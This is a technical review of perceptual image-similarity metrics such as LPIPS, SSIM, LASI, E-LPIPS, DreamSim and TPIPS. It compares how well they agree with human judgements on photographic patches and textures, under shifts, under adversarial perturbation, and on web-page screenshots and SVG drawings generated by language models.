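Zhang and colleagues worried that people doing this task could choose which kind of similarity to judge, such as colour or sharpness, so they ran a second experiment on just-noticeable differences. A worker saw one patch for a second, a blank for a quarter of a second and then another patch for a second, and said whether the two patches were the same. This question has a correct answer, and a good metric should give small distances to pairs that people mistake for identical. Across the metrics tested, scores on the two experiments had a correlation of 0.928, so the forced choices don't seem to reflect only personal preferences about what to compare.

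### How often LPIPS agrees with people

The agreement score gives a metric partial credit when people disagree. If four people out of five prefer version A, a metric that picks A gets 0.8 and one that picks B gets 0.2. Random guessing scores 50% on average. The human score is the chance that two random judgements of the same triplet match, which in this example is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A metric can therefore beat the human score by always picking the version most people prefer, which would score about 80% on the full test.

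| Metric | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Squared pixel error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network (random filters) | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, learned weights (LPIPS) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG, equal weights | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
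| VGG, learned weights (LPIPS) | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| SqueezeNet, equal weights | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| SqueezeNet, learned weights (LPIPS) | 79.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |

SSIM did no better overall than plain pixel error, and LPIPS closed about 60% of the gap between SSIM's score and people's. SSIM trailed LPIPS most on the standard operations, where it scored 60.3% and the AlexNet version of LPIPS scored 73.9%. The gap was smaller on flaws made by neural networks, where they scored 79.1% and 83.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shifts and warps among the standard operations, which SSIM was not designed to handle. LPIPS also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of damage, but AlexNet with equal weights, which had none of this training, still scored 70.6% on the standard operations.

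Most of the improvement over SSIM comes from the classifier's features, because learning the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the real algorithms. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting training change the whole network. This raised AlexNet's agreement on the artificial distortions from 78.7% to 80.6%, but lowered it on the real algorithms from 65.3% to 64.3%, which is below the score with equal weights. The network had apparently overfit to the distortions it was trained on.

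The features do have to come from some kind of training, since random filters hardly beat SSIM, but the training doesn't need labels. A network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 68.1%, and one trained to generate images scored 68.4%, both about as good as the classifiers. One explanation is that such training produces filters like those in early human vision. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) measured how selectively a network's features respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, and found that more selective features better predicted human judgements of quality.

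Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) re-tested LPIPS in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* and found a smaller advantage over SSIM. LPIPS scored 66.2%, SSIM 64.1% and people 73.1% on the same test patches. Their average counts every triplet equally instead of every test set, but this explains little of the drop. The version of LPIPS may explain more, since 66.2% is close to what VGG with equal weights scored in 2018. The best of the 13 metrics they compared, their own model, reached 68.8%.

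### AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet

The official LPIPS software can use any of the three networks in the table. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (layers of filters), and LPIPS uses the activations from all of them. VGG is deeper and larger, at 58.9 MB compared with AlexNet's 9.1 MB, and LPIPS uses activations from five points in the network. SqueezeNet is only 2.8 MB but classifies images about as well as AlexNet.

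AlexNet is the default network. According to the software's documentation, PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, it is the fastest of the three and the best for scoring, while VGG is closer to the older perceptual losses and suits training or optimising against the score. Each network has its own features and weights, so a score of 0.2 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.2 from another, and the documentation asks researchers to state which version they used.

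### Better classifiers can make worse metrics

Zhang and colleagues concluded that "a good feature is a good feature". Among networks with a similar design to AlexNet, those that recognised objects better also tended to agree more with people's judgements of patches, with a correlation of 0.64. This suggested that simply replacing AlexNet with a more accurate classifier would improve LPIPS.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* They trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and measured how often each network, using equal weights, agreed with people. Agreement rose with accuracy among poor classifiers, peaked at an accuracy of roughly 20 to 40%, and then fell. EfficientNet-B5, a modern design, classified 66.3% of images correctly but agreed with people only 67.2% of the time, less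 often than the older and less accurate AlexNet. The best standard design was ResNet-6, a very shallow network, which agreed with people 69.1% of the time.

The same network can also get worse at judging similarity as it trains. The 200-layer ResNet-200 scored 67.6% after full training but 69.5% when Kumar and colleagues stopped training in the first few epochs (passes over the training images). Making networks narrower or shallower often helped too. These differences are consistent, but small compared with the gap of nearly seven points between SSIM and LPIPS, and all the modern classifiers still beat SSIM.

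Nobody has a good explanation for the decline. Kumar and colleagues found no link between agreement and how strongly the networks' distances responded to blur and noise. This counts against the obvious guess that accurate classifiers learn to disregard such damage because it doesn't change what the object is. They also ruled out a greater reliance on fine detail, a loss of good features in particular layers and the large number of ImageNet classes as full explanations. Learning channel weights from human choices, as LPIPS does, narrowed ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8.

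In one experiment, they averaged each channel over the whole patch and compared the averages, instead of comparing activations position by position. An early-stopped ResNet-6 with this distance reached 70.2%, equal to the best LPIPS variant of 2018, without training on any human judgements. The result suggests that exact position matters little to people when they compare small damaged patches. On a web page, though, averaging over all positions would discard the layout.

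Training networks to classify images may be part of the trouble. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same network design on different mixtures of two goals, labelling images and modelling which images are likely to occur. Agreement on the forced-choice patches was highest with about 60% modelling and 40% labelling.

### A metric without a neural network

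*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) challenges the need for deep features more strongly. Its metric, LASI (linear autoregressive similarity index), uses no neural network or training data. LASI was developed from a lossless image compression method that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it.

LASI goes through an image row by row. For each pixel $i$, it collects the $N$ nearest earlier pixel values, usually 12, in a vector $n_i$. It then finds the coefficients that would have best predicted the earlier pixels from their own neighbours:

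$$w_i = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j<i} \omega^{\ell_{ij}} \left(n_j^{\top} w - x_j\right)^2 .$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. With $\omega = 0.8$, a pixel's influence shrinks by a fifth with each step away. The coefficients describe the local texture. For example, the pixel to the left is a good predictor in horizontal stripes, while the pixel above is better in vertical stripes. The LASI distance between two images is the length of the difference between their coefficient vectors, averaged over all pixels.

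LASI averaged 68.4% on the six forced-choice test sets, against 69.8% for the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 63.1% for multi-scale SSIM. (The LASI paper lists 81.4% for LPIPS on super-resolution, which must be an error, because always siding with the majority would score only 80.1% there and the highest figure in the 2018 table is 71.7%.) LASI was weakest relative to LPIPS on colouring, where it scored 62.1% against 65.3%. On just-noticeable differences, it did better than LPIPS for standard operations and worse for flaws made by neural networks.

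LASI and LPIPS are not interchangeable, even though their scores are similar. Severo and colleagues started from a noisy picture and changed its pixels step by step, holding the LASI distance to the original fixed while pushing the LPIPS distance up or down. This produced pairs of pictures with equal LASI distances, although one was visibly closer to the original. When they held the LPIPS distance fixed and varied the LASI distance instead, they found such pairs for LPIPS too.

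LASI comes close to LPIPS on this dataset without having learned anything about objects. Severo and colleagues suggest that deep features and linear prediction may work for different reasons, or that BAPPS may be a poor guide to how well metrics perform on anything beyond small patches.

### Beyond small photographic patches

A web page of 1920 by 1080 pixels is about as large as 500 of these patches. One patch would hold two or three lines of ordinary body text, with about eight letters on each line. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of a scene from influencing people's choices. Their results are good evidence that LPIPS beats SSIM at ranking blurred, noisy or slightly warped versions of a photographic patch. The training included no examples of missing buttons, misspelt headings or collapsed columns, so the results are not direct evidence about such errors.

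The 2026 re-test shows that the judgements are also fairly simple. Zhao and colleagues fitted a model that places each image in a space with a chosen number of dimensions and predicts that people pick the version nearer to the reference. For BAPPS, three dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the model's advantage over guessing. With only two, one seemed to track texture and the other colour. The model needed 96 dimensions for NIGHTS, a set of whole pictures that an image generator made from the same prompt, which differ in things like arrangement and content. A model fitted to BAPPS worked almost as well on another collection of damaged photographs but much worse on NIGHTS. LPIPS still beat SSIM on NIGHTS, with 74.5% against 62.1%, so its features carry some information about higher-level similarity.

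*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) adjusted several vision models to match people's judgements about which objects are alike in meaning. The models' agreement with the human judgements in BAPPS hardly changed. A good BAPPS score is therefore weak evidence that a metric can detect whether a chart still has the right content.

Even for damaged photographs, LPIPS may not beat SSIM's relatives on whole pictures. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) reports that LPIPS beat multi-scale SSIM on BAPPS by 69.2% to 61.7%. But on TID2013, a collection of 3,000 damaged versions of full-size photographs, multi-scale SSIM did better, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.67 for LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues had come closer to the best traditional metric on TID2013 with AlexNet's features, by resizing the pictures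 to five sizes and averaging the distances. LPIPS is usually run at only one size.

Retraining LPIPS on the kind of image it will score can make it more accurate. *Textured Mesh Quality Assessment* (2022) adapted LPIPS to pictures of 3D models by training it on people's ratings of such pictures, each divided into up to 150 patches. The adapted version agreed with people much better than the original did.

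A benchmark that averages LPIPS over hundreds of different pages also assumes that equal distances are equally bad on all of them. The forced choices never tested this. Each choice was between two versions of the same patch, so LPIPS was trained to rank attempts at one reference, not to make 0.2 on a page of text look as good as 0.2 on a page of photographs. The experiment on just-noticeable differences did pool pairs from different patches, but people reported only whether they noticed any change, not how serious it was.

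## Where do SSIM and LPIPS disagree with people about photographs?

SSIM and LPIPS both compare each position in one image with the same position in the other. This suits compression, which damages a photograph but leaves everything in place. It is less suitable when software has invented missing detail, or when the two images show different patches of the same lawn or the same dog in different poses. Tests on such images reveal several faults, and a metric can have one without the others.

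### Blur that scores well

Super-resolution software estimates the detail that a small photograph lacks. Early neural networks for this were trained to minimise pixel error. Later ones were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Many recent ones are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps.

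Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared three generations of restoration methods (networks trained on pixel error, GANs and diffusion models) on 100 images. PSNR and SSIM often fell as the methods became more realistic. In examples showing a building, a face and animal fur, the networks trained on pixel error got the best PSNR and SSIM, although they had smoothed away the fine detail. LPIPS correctly ranked the GANs above these networks, but it also ranked the GANs above the diffusion models, which had produced more convincing faces and fur. The team judged how the pictures looked themselves rather than using a panel of raters, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

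Researchers rarely ask people to judge the output of image restoration models. Hu and colleagues surveyed 26 such models from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 25 were evaluated with PSNR and 22 with SSIM, but only five with a user study.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) compared 16 super-resolution methods on error and realism. It measured realism with NIQE, a no-reference metric of how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs. No method did very well on both. Among the best methods, those with less error had worse realism scores, whether error was measured with pixel differences, SSIM, multi-scale SSIM or a distance between VGG features. People had rated the images from one GAN, SRGAN, as excellent, but every full-reference metric in the comparison disagreed with those ratings.

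### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli proved that a better metric can't fully solve the problem, although many researchers took such results as a sign that the field needed one.

Suppose a photograph contains fine black and white stripes, and shrinking it turns them into plain grey. The small version no longer shows whether the first stripe was black or white, and both are equally likely. A program that restores the patch as mid-grey is off by 127.5 at every pixel, so its MSE is about 16,256. A program that draws one of the two striped patterns at random is exactly right half the time and off by 255 at every pixel the other half, so its average MSE is about 32,513. The grey patch has half the average error, even though the original patch must have been striped.

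In the general version, a program takes a degraded copy $Y$ of an original image $X$ and produces a restoration $\hat{X}$ from $Y$ alone. Distortion is the average of some full-reference distance $\Delta(X,\hat{X})$ over many images. Perceptual quality is $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$, the gap between the probability distributions of real images and the program's outputs. This gap is zero when the outputs, taken as a whole, are statistically the same as real images.

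This definition of quality comes from experiments in which people guess whether an image is real. When half the images are real, the best possible observer succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}),$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.4 lets the observer be right 70% of the time, and a distance of 0 leaves only guessing. The best quality that any program can reach with an average distortion of at most $D$ is then

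$$P(D) = \min\left\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D \,\right\},$$

where the minimum covers every program that works from $Y$ alone.

Blau and Michaeli show that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, so a stricter limit on error cannot improve realism. This follows almost from the definition, because a looser limit admits more programs. Their more surprising theorems are about the program with the least distortion. If degrading the image destroys information and only one program reaches the minimum distortion, its outputs can match the distribution of real images only by a coincidence that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images can break. If several programs tie for the minimum, at least one of them fails to match that distribution. These results hold for any distance $\Delta$, including one based on SSIM or on the features of a neural network.

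For most common choices of $d$ the curve is also convex, so the trade is steepest at its ends. A program that already has very low error must give up a lot of realism to reduce the error a little further. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum MSE, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. A program gets perfect realism at exactly twice the minimum if it picks at random among all the originals that could have produced $Y$, according to their probabilities, as the random stripes do.

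The theorems don't rule out better metrics. Blau and Michaeli found a milder trade-off between error and realism for distances that capture more of an image's meaning. A program far from the limit can also improve both at once, and in that range full-reference scores can track people's ratings well. The theorems apply only when the input lacks some information about the target image. A model given the whole target could in principle copy it exactly, with no error and no loss of realism.

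Where information is missing, though, no distance to a reference can also measure realism. A program that ignores its input and returns a random real photograph produces a perfectly realistic image that is almost always wrong. Detecting that error requires the original, whereas the grey patch's fault shows up when it is compared with real images in general. Blau and Michaeli therefore recommend reporting both a full-reference and a no-reference metric.

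The same conflict affects compression. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) showed that making the output realistic generally requires either more bits or more distortion. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes from this that, in codecs that use neural networks, a better distance measure will not remove all artefacts unless the compressed file allows perfect reconstruction. Theorists still use this framework, which *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) presents as Claude Shannon's classic limit on compression with an added constraint on how far the outputs may depart from the distribution of the source.

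### The right texture in the wrong place

People see grass in two patches of the same lawn without checking whether each blade is in the same position, but SSIM depends on how well the blades line up. Suppose both patches have the same mean and a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, but the positions of their blades are unrelated, so the covariance is about zero on average. SSIM is then $58.5/(1600 + 1600 + 58.5)$, or 0.018. Against either patch, a plain grey patch of the same average brightness scores $58.5/(1600+58.5)$, or 0.035. Both scores are close to zero, but the blank patch gets the higher one.

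LPIPS has a milder form of this problem. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, tested LPIPS on nine photographs of textures such as grass, pebbles and marble. They cut thousands of crops from each photograph and used three methods to synthesise new patches of the same texture. For each texture, they measured 10,000 distances between pairs of real crops and 10,000 between real crops and the patches from each method. They expected a good metric to assign a smaller distance to two real crops than to a real crop and a synthesised patch.

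| Texture | LPIPS, two real crops | LPIPS, real and synthetic | DreamSim, two real crops | DreamSim, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.288 | 0.272 to 0.284 | 0.198 | 0.268 to 0.294 |
| Pebble | 0.436 | 0.429 to 0.456 | 0.176 | 0.224 to 0.354 |
| Star | 0.345 | 0.336 to 0.337 | 0.101 | 0.122 to 0.208 |
| Flower | 0.307 | 0.299 to 0.307 | 0.103 | 0.094 to 0.134 |

LPIPS did not give two real crops the smallest average distance for any of the nine textures. DISTS, a metric built to compare texture statistics over the whole image, gave them the smallest average for four textures, and DreamSim, which was trained on people's comparisons of whole pictures, did so for seven. The differences between the LPIPS averages are mostly smaller than the spread between individual pairs, so LPIPS hardly distinguishes real texture from imitation in this test. Zhao and Simoncelli collected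 no ratings for the test and assumed that people find real crops more alike. That assumption seems safe for a poor imitation but less certain for a very good one.

### Shifts too small to notice

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, measured how far a picture can shift before people notice. They cropped a 256 by 256 pixel square from each of 50 photographs, then cropped each photograph again with the frame moved 0 to 9 pixels. Thirty people saw pairs of these crops side by side and said whether the two were the same.

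Participants answered "same" 93% of the time with no shift, 81% with a shift of one pixel, 56% with two, 35% with three and 10% with nine. They knew that some pictures might have moved, which probably made them more alert than an ordinary viewer. They reported only whether they could see a difference, so the study doesn't show how much a visible shift of nine pixels would bother anyone.

The second part of the study used the forced-choice triplets behind LPIPS, each with a reference and two altered versions. Ghildyal and Liu shifted both altered versions sideways by the same amount, but not the reference, and counted how often this changed which version a metric rated closer to the reference. They ran the test at two image sizes.

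| Metric | 64-pixel images, 1-pixel shift | 64-pixel images, 3-pixel shift | 256-pixel images, 1-pixel shift | 256-pixel images, 3-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| Complex-wavelet SSIM | 11.3% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

LPIPS is clearly steadier than SSIM when images are shifted by three pixels, but the two are nearly level for one-pixel shifts of the larger images. Despite its success with shifted digits, complex-wavelet SSIM changed its choice more often than ordinary SSIM when the larger images were shifted by one pixel.

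The rates may also understate the problem, because both versions moved together and much of the penalty probably cancelled out. On a benchmark, one model's output may be a pixel out of place while another's is not. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested single pairs, using people's judgements of whether they could see any difference. Moving the reference by one pixel lowered multi-scale SSIM's score on this test by almost 12 points. Moving it by two pixels lowered the score by about 18 points, but lowered the score of LPIPS with learned weights by only about 3. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) reports that a slight misalignment in portraits changed PSNR and SSIM a lot, but LPIPS only a little.

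LPIPS reacts to small shifts partly because its network keeps only some positions as it moves to coarser grids, and a shift changes which details fall on those positions. Ghildyal and Liu made the metric more tolerant of shifts by adding filters that blur the activations slightly before this step, and by changing how the network pools activations and treats the image's edges. Their version agreed with people on 70.4% of the 256-pixel triplets, almost the same as the 70.5% for an ordinary LPIPS that they retrained in the same way.

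### Images altered to fool LPIPS

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, set out to make LPIPS fail in both directions, using 30 images for each attack.

The first attack changed the pixels of a source image step by step to resemble an unrelated picture, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the source no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images looked very different from the source. When the attack used the VGG version of LPIPS, their pixel values were on average 16 times as far from the source as the noisy copy's. With the SqueezeNet version, they were 15 times as far.

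The second attack changed pixel values only slightly while maximizing the LPIPS distance. With VGG, the distance reached 3.1 times the average distance between different images in the set, although people would have struggled to see any change. With SqueezeNet, it reached 1.7 times that average.

Kettunen and colleagues trace both failures to how unevenly LPIPS responds to small changes. The change that affected the score most had about 100 million times the effect of the one that affected it least. For a simplified version of their own metric, the ratio was about 26,000.

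That metric, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many such transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x), T(y))\right].$$

Each transformation combines steps such as shifting the picture by up to seven pixels, flipping it, swapping its colour channels, darkening it and shrinking it. An attack now has to work under all these transformations at once. E-LPIPS also compares more layers of the network and randomly switches off a few activations. With these changes, the first attack reached only 3 times the distance of the noisy copy, and the second only 0.63 times the average distance between different images. Agreement with people was 69.2%, about the same as for the two ordinary versions (68.7% and 70.1%). A precise score requires averaging at least 300 runs.

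E-LPIPS resists attacks but is more sensitive than ordinary LPIPS to small shifts. In the test by Ghildyal and Liu, a one-pixel shift reversed the E-LPIPS ranking on 5.8% of the 256-pixel triplets, about twice the rate for ordinary LPIPS. One likely reason is that E-LPIPS moves both images together, so they stay misaligned. The attacks prove that LPIPS can be badly wrong, but they needed deliberate optimisation, so they give little indication of how often ordinary photographs cause such errors.

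### Pose, layout and objects

The tests above left the content of each photograph unchanged. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) collected judgements on pictures that differ in pose, viewing angle, shape, colour or number of objects. The paper calls this mid-level similarity because it lies between damage to pixels and differences of category, such as kitchen versus beach.

NIGHTS is a dataset of human similarity judgments that began as 100,000 image triplets generated by Stable Diffusion. All three images in a triplet came from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. Online workers saw one image as the reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it. The researchers wanted choices that people make instantly and share, so they ran up to ten rounds of voting and dropped every triplet on which the votes split. They kept 20,019 triplets with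 at least six unanimous votes each.

DreamSim, the metric that the team built from these data, uses three image encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO), networks that each turn a whole picture into one vector. It joins the three vectors for each picture and measures the angle between the joined vectors of two pictures. Without adjustment, the three encoders together agreed with people on 90.8% of the test triplets. Fu and colleagues then trained a small set of added parameters to make the picture that people chose closer by a set margin, which raised agreement to 96.2%.

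The DreamSim paper compared metrics on 10,000 random triplets of ordinary photographs with labelled contents to see what drives the scores. LPIPS followed the overall mix of colours more closely than DreamSim did. DreamSim depended more on objects and people, and less on areas such as sky and road. In a separate study, people compared each metric's best matches for a query, retrieved from a collection that included sketches and cartoons. They preferred DreamSim's matches 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%, which leaves 15% for LPIPS and DISTS together.

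The 96.2% needs careful interpretation because the voting removed about four-fifths of the triplets, including all those on which people disagreed. The remaining triplets are easier for a metric because their answers are obvious to people. Even so, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* that LPIPS agreed with people on only 76.4% of the triplets in NIGHTS, which is strong evidence that it misses something people see at once.

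### Similar in what respect?

When people disagree about which of two pictures is closer to a reference, they may be judging different things. One picture may match the colour of a cow in the reference, and the other its pose. A metric that returns one number for each picture paired with the reference must rank the same picture first for both colour and pose, so it will get one of them wrong. *CLPIPS* similarly points out that LPIPS has a single scale, which takes no account of whether a user of an image generator cares most about colour, composition or style.

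Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements to study this. They generated 24,342 sets of three pictures, designed so that different pictures would stand out in different respects, such as lighting, pose or background. They then asked people which picture was the odd one out in a particular respect, and five people answered each question.

They used the answers to train TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity), a vision-language model that takes two images and a phrase naming the respect. If $s_{ij}$ is its similarity score for images $i$ and $j$, the predicted probability that the third image, $k$, is the odd one out is

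$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{12}/\tau) + \exp(s_{13}/\tau) + \exp(s_{23}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the model favours the highest score. Training moves these probabilities towards the shares of people's votes. The best version agreed with a random person's answer 64.7% of the time, when two people agreed with each other 67.5% of the time and guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, reached 58.4%. DreamSim reached 50.5% and LPIPS 46.2%, but neither can take the phrase into account, so no metric of their kind could have done very well.

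Wang and colleagues also asked which picture looked most different overall, which is a fairer test of metrics that give a single number. LPIPS scored 53.9%, DreamSim 65.1% and TPIPS, which accepts a prompt, 66.5%. One number can therefore capture overall similarity about as well as a model that accepts a prompt, if the metric learned from suitable judgements. Users still can't tell from that number whether a low score comes from the colour or the pose.

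A second test used the output of 17 recent programs that edit photographs, combine them, or build 3D scenes and objects from them. People saw a reference and two outputs, and chose which output was closer to the reference in a specified respect.

| Task | LPIPS | DreamSim | TPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photograph | 62.2% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| Placing a person in a new background | 69.4% | 67.0% | 75.6% |
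| Showing a scene from a new viewpoint | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Building a 3D object from one picture | 65.9% | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| All comparisons | 69.5% | 72.9% | 79.3% |

Surprisingly, LPIPS did just as well as DreamSim on new viewpoints. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) argues that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS suit this task poorly because slight differences in camera angle or surroundings distort their scores, and it proposes DreamSim instead. In this test, though, the programs drew each scene from exactly the position of the reference photograph, so the images should have lined up closely. The 3D objects appeared at varying angles, and there LPIPS fell ten points behind DreamSim. The test covered only six scenes and three programs for new viewpoints, so the 96.9% may not hold more widely.

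TPIPS takes much more computing than LPIPS, and it does not fully separate one kind of similarity from another. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare images with a picture of two ducks by number of objects alone, it ranked other pairs of ducks above pairs of other things. LPIPS also scored slightly higher on the small damaged patches it was trained on, with 68.4% against 67.3%. The team's test of outside programs excluded edits to charts and text, so the results don't show how any of these metrics handle a wrong label or a misspelt heading.

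## Do the scores agree with people about web pages and graphics drawn by language models?

A language model that rebuilds a web page can reproduce every word but put half of them in the wrong place, an error that compression never causes in a photograph. In *MRWeb*, Wan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested whether image metrics agree with people about such pages. They sampled 600 pairs of screenshots, each showing an original page and a copy coded by a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro). Fourteen college students rated how similar the two pages looked, in five steps from "Highly Dissimilar" to "Highly Similar". The team put each student's ratings on a common scale, removed outliers and averaged the rest.

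The table gives each measure's rank correlation with these averages, first for all pairs and then for three equal-sized groups, divided by how similar people found the pages. The figures are absolute values, so a value near zero could have either sign.

| Measure | All 600 pairs | Least similar third | Middle third | Most similar third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.542 | 0.401 | 0.212 | 0.330 |
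| Normalised earth mover's distance | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.209 | 0.328 |
| PSNR | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.191 | 0.264 |
| CLIP embedding similarity | 0.340 | 0.058 | 0.145 | 0.361 |
| SSIM | 0.218 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.379 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.367 |

SSIM and LPIPS came last, behind the pixel error they were meant to replace. (Earth mover's distance is the least total change that turns one image's pixel values into the other's.) With 600 pairs, the gap between 0.542 and 0.218 is far too large to be due to chance.

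Wan and colleagues point out that SSIM, CLIP and LPIPS produced few outliers, meaning pages where the rating predicted from the metric was very far from people's rating. This is weak evidence that the metrics agree with people, because a metric that carries little information leads to a middling prediction for every page, which is rarely very far off. Despite having few outliers, LPIPS had a larger typical error than any other measure.

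The students agreed with one another at 0.640, averaged over all pairs of students. Wan and colleagues use this as the benchmark for the metrics, which makes the 0.542 for mean absolute error look close to the human limit. But each metric was up against an average of several ratings, which is less noisy than one student's. If $k$ people rate each pair and any two of them correlate at $r$, a perfect metric would correlate with their average at about

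$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}} .$$

For $r = 0.64$, this is 0.92 with three raters and 0.98 with fourteen. The best measure in the table is far below both values.

### Close copies and poor ones

SSIM and LPIPS showed no detectable correlation with people's judgments on the less similar two thirds of the pairs. All four of their correlations there were below about 0.14, the level needed to distinguish a correlation from zero with 200 pairs in a group. On the most similar third, they reached 0.379 and 0.367, slightly higher than mean absolute error, but 200 pairs are too few to distinguish 0.38 from 0.33.

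SSIM's correlation rose from 0.218 overall to 0.379 among the close copies, even though splitting data into narrow groups usually lowers a correlation, because the images in each group differ less. The correlation for mean absolute error did fall. So SSIM measures something people notice, but only once the two pages roughly line up.

Most of the pages didn't line up with the originals. Wan and colleagues found that the models had moved links and images by an average of 21.5% of the page's width or height, whichever shift was larger. On a page 2,000 pixels tall, that could be 430 pixels. The elements' sizes were also off by 36% on average, though their text and colours were nearly right. LPIPS tolerates a shift of only a few pixels, so after a shift of 430 it compares a photograph with whatever is now in its place.

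Mean absolute error also compares position by position, so misplacement alone doesn't explain why it did better. Wan and colleagues note that web developers often lay a design over the finished page and look for differences between pixels. That may explain why developers like pixel error, but not why students' impressions would agree with it. A more likely reason is that mean absolute error depends heavily on large areas of colour, such as a dark header or a big photograph. SSIM barely changes when a white background turns pale grey, but it penalises every line of text out of place. The raters in Design2Code also gave layout and colour priority over text.

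### Random noise at the edge of the page

The low scores for SSIM and LPIPS may partly come from how Wan and colleagues prepared the images. An original page and its copy often differ in height, and most metrics need two images of equal size. They filled the gap with random noise for every metric except CLIP.

Suppose the noise takes all grey levels from 0 to 255 equally often and is compared with a white part of the other page. The noise has a mean of 127.5 and a variance of about 5,460, so SSIM's contrast term is $58.5/(5460 + 58.5)$, or 0.011, and its luminance term is 0.80. Each such window therefore scores about 0.01, whereas white padding would score 1.

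In an invented example, the original page is 2,000 pixels tall. Copy A is excellent but stops at 1,400 pixels because the model left out a mostly empty footer. Its SSIM is 0.90 where the pages overlap, but padding the missing part with noise lowers the score to $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.01$, or 0.63. Copy B has the right height but a muddled layout, and it scores higher, at 0.70, though most people would probably prefer A. With white padding, A would have scored about 0.93.

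The noise should distort LPIPS in a similar way. Noise triggers filters that plain background does not, so the two images' activations differ sharply throughout the padding. Filters in later layers also cover wide areas, so the noise changes their output some distance into the real page.

The split by similarity fits this explanation, because close copies tend to have nearly the right height and so need little padding. But the noise also distorts mean absolute error, by an average of 127.5 levels at padded pixels opposite white. That is half of the metric's full range, while SSIM loses nearly all of its range at such pixels. Padding could even have helped mean absolute error by making it a rough measure of whether the page had the right length. Wan and colleagues did not repeat the test with white padding or cropped pages, so nobody can tell from their results how much of SSIM's and LPIPS's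 failure is due to the noise. CLIP's 0.340 isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, because they computed it on pages without the noise.

### Icons and the prompts behind them

In *SVGauge*, Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025) studied drawings in SVG, a text format that describes an image as shapes and paths. They collected 333 drawings from the web, ranging from plain black icons to elaborate illustrations, and had a vision-language model describe each one. Eight language models then wrote SVG code from the descriptions. Forty people, some of them AI researchers, rated the results from 1 to 5.

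LPIPS had a rank correlation of −0.140 with the ratings of single drawings. The negative sign is the right one for a distance, but the relationship is very weak. Across the eight generators' average scores, the correlation was −0.762. (Zini and colleagues did not test SSIM.)

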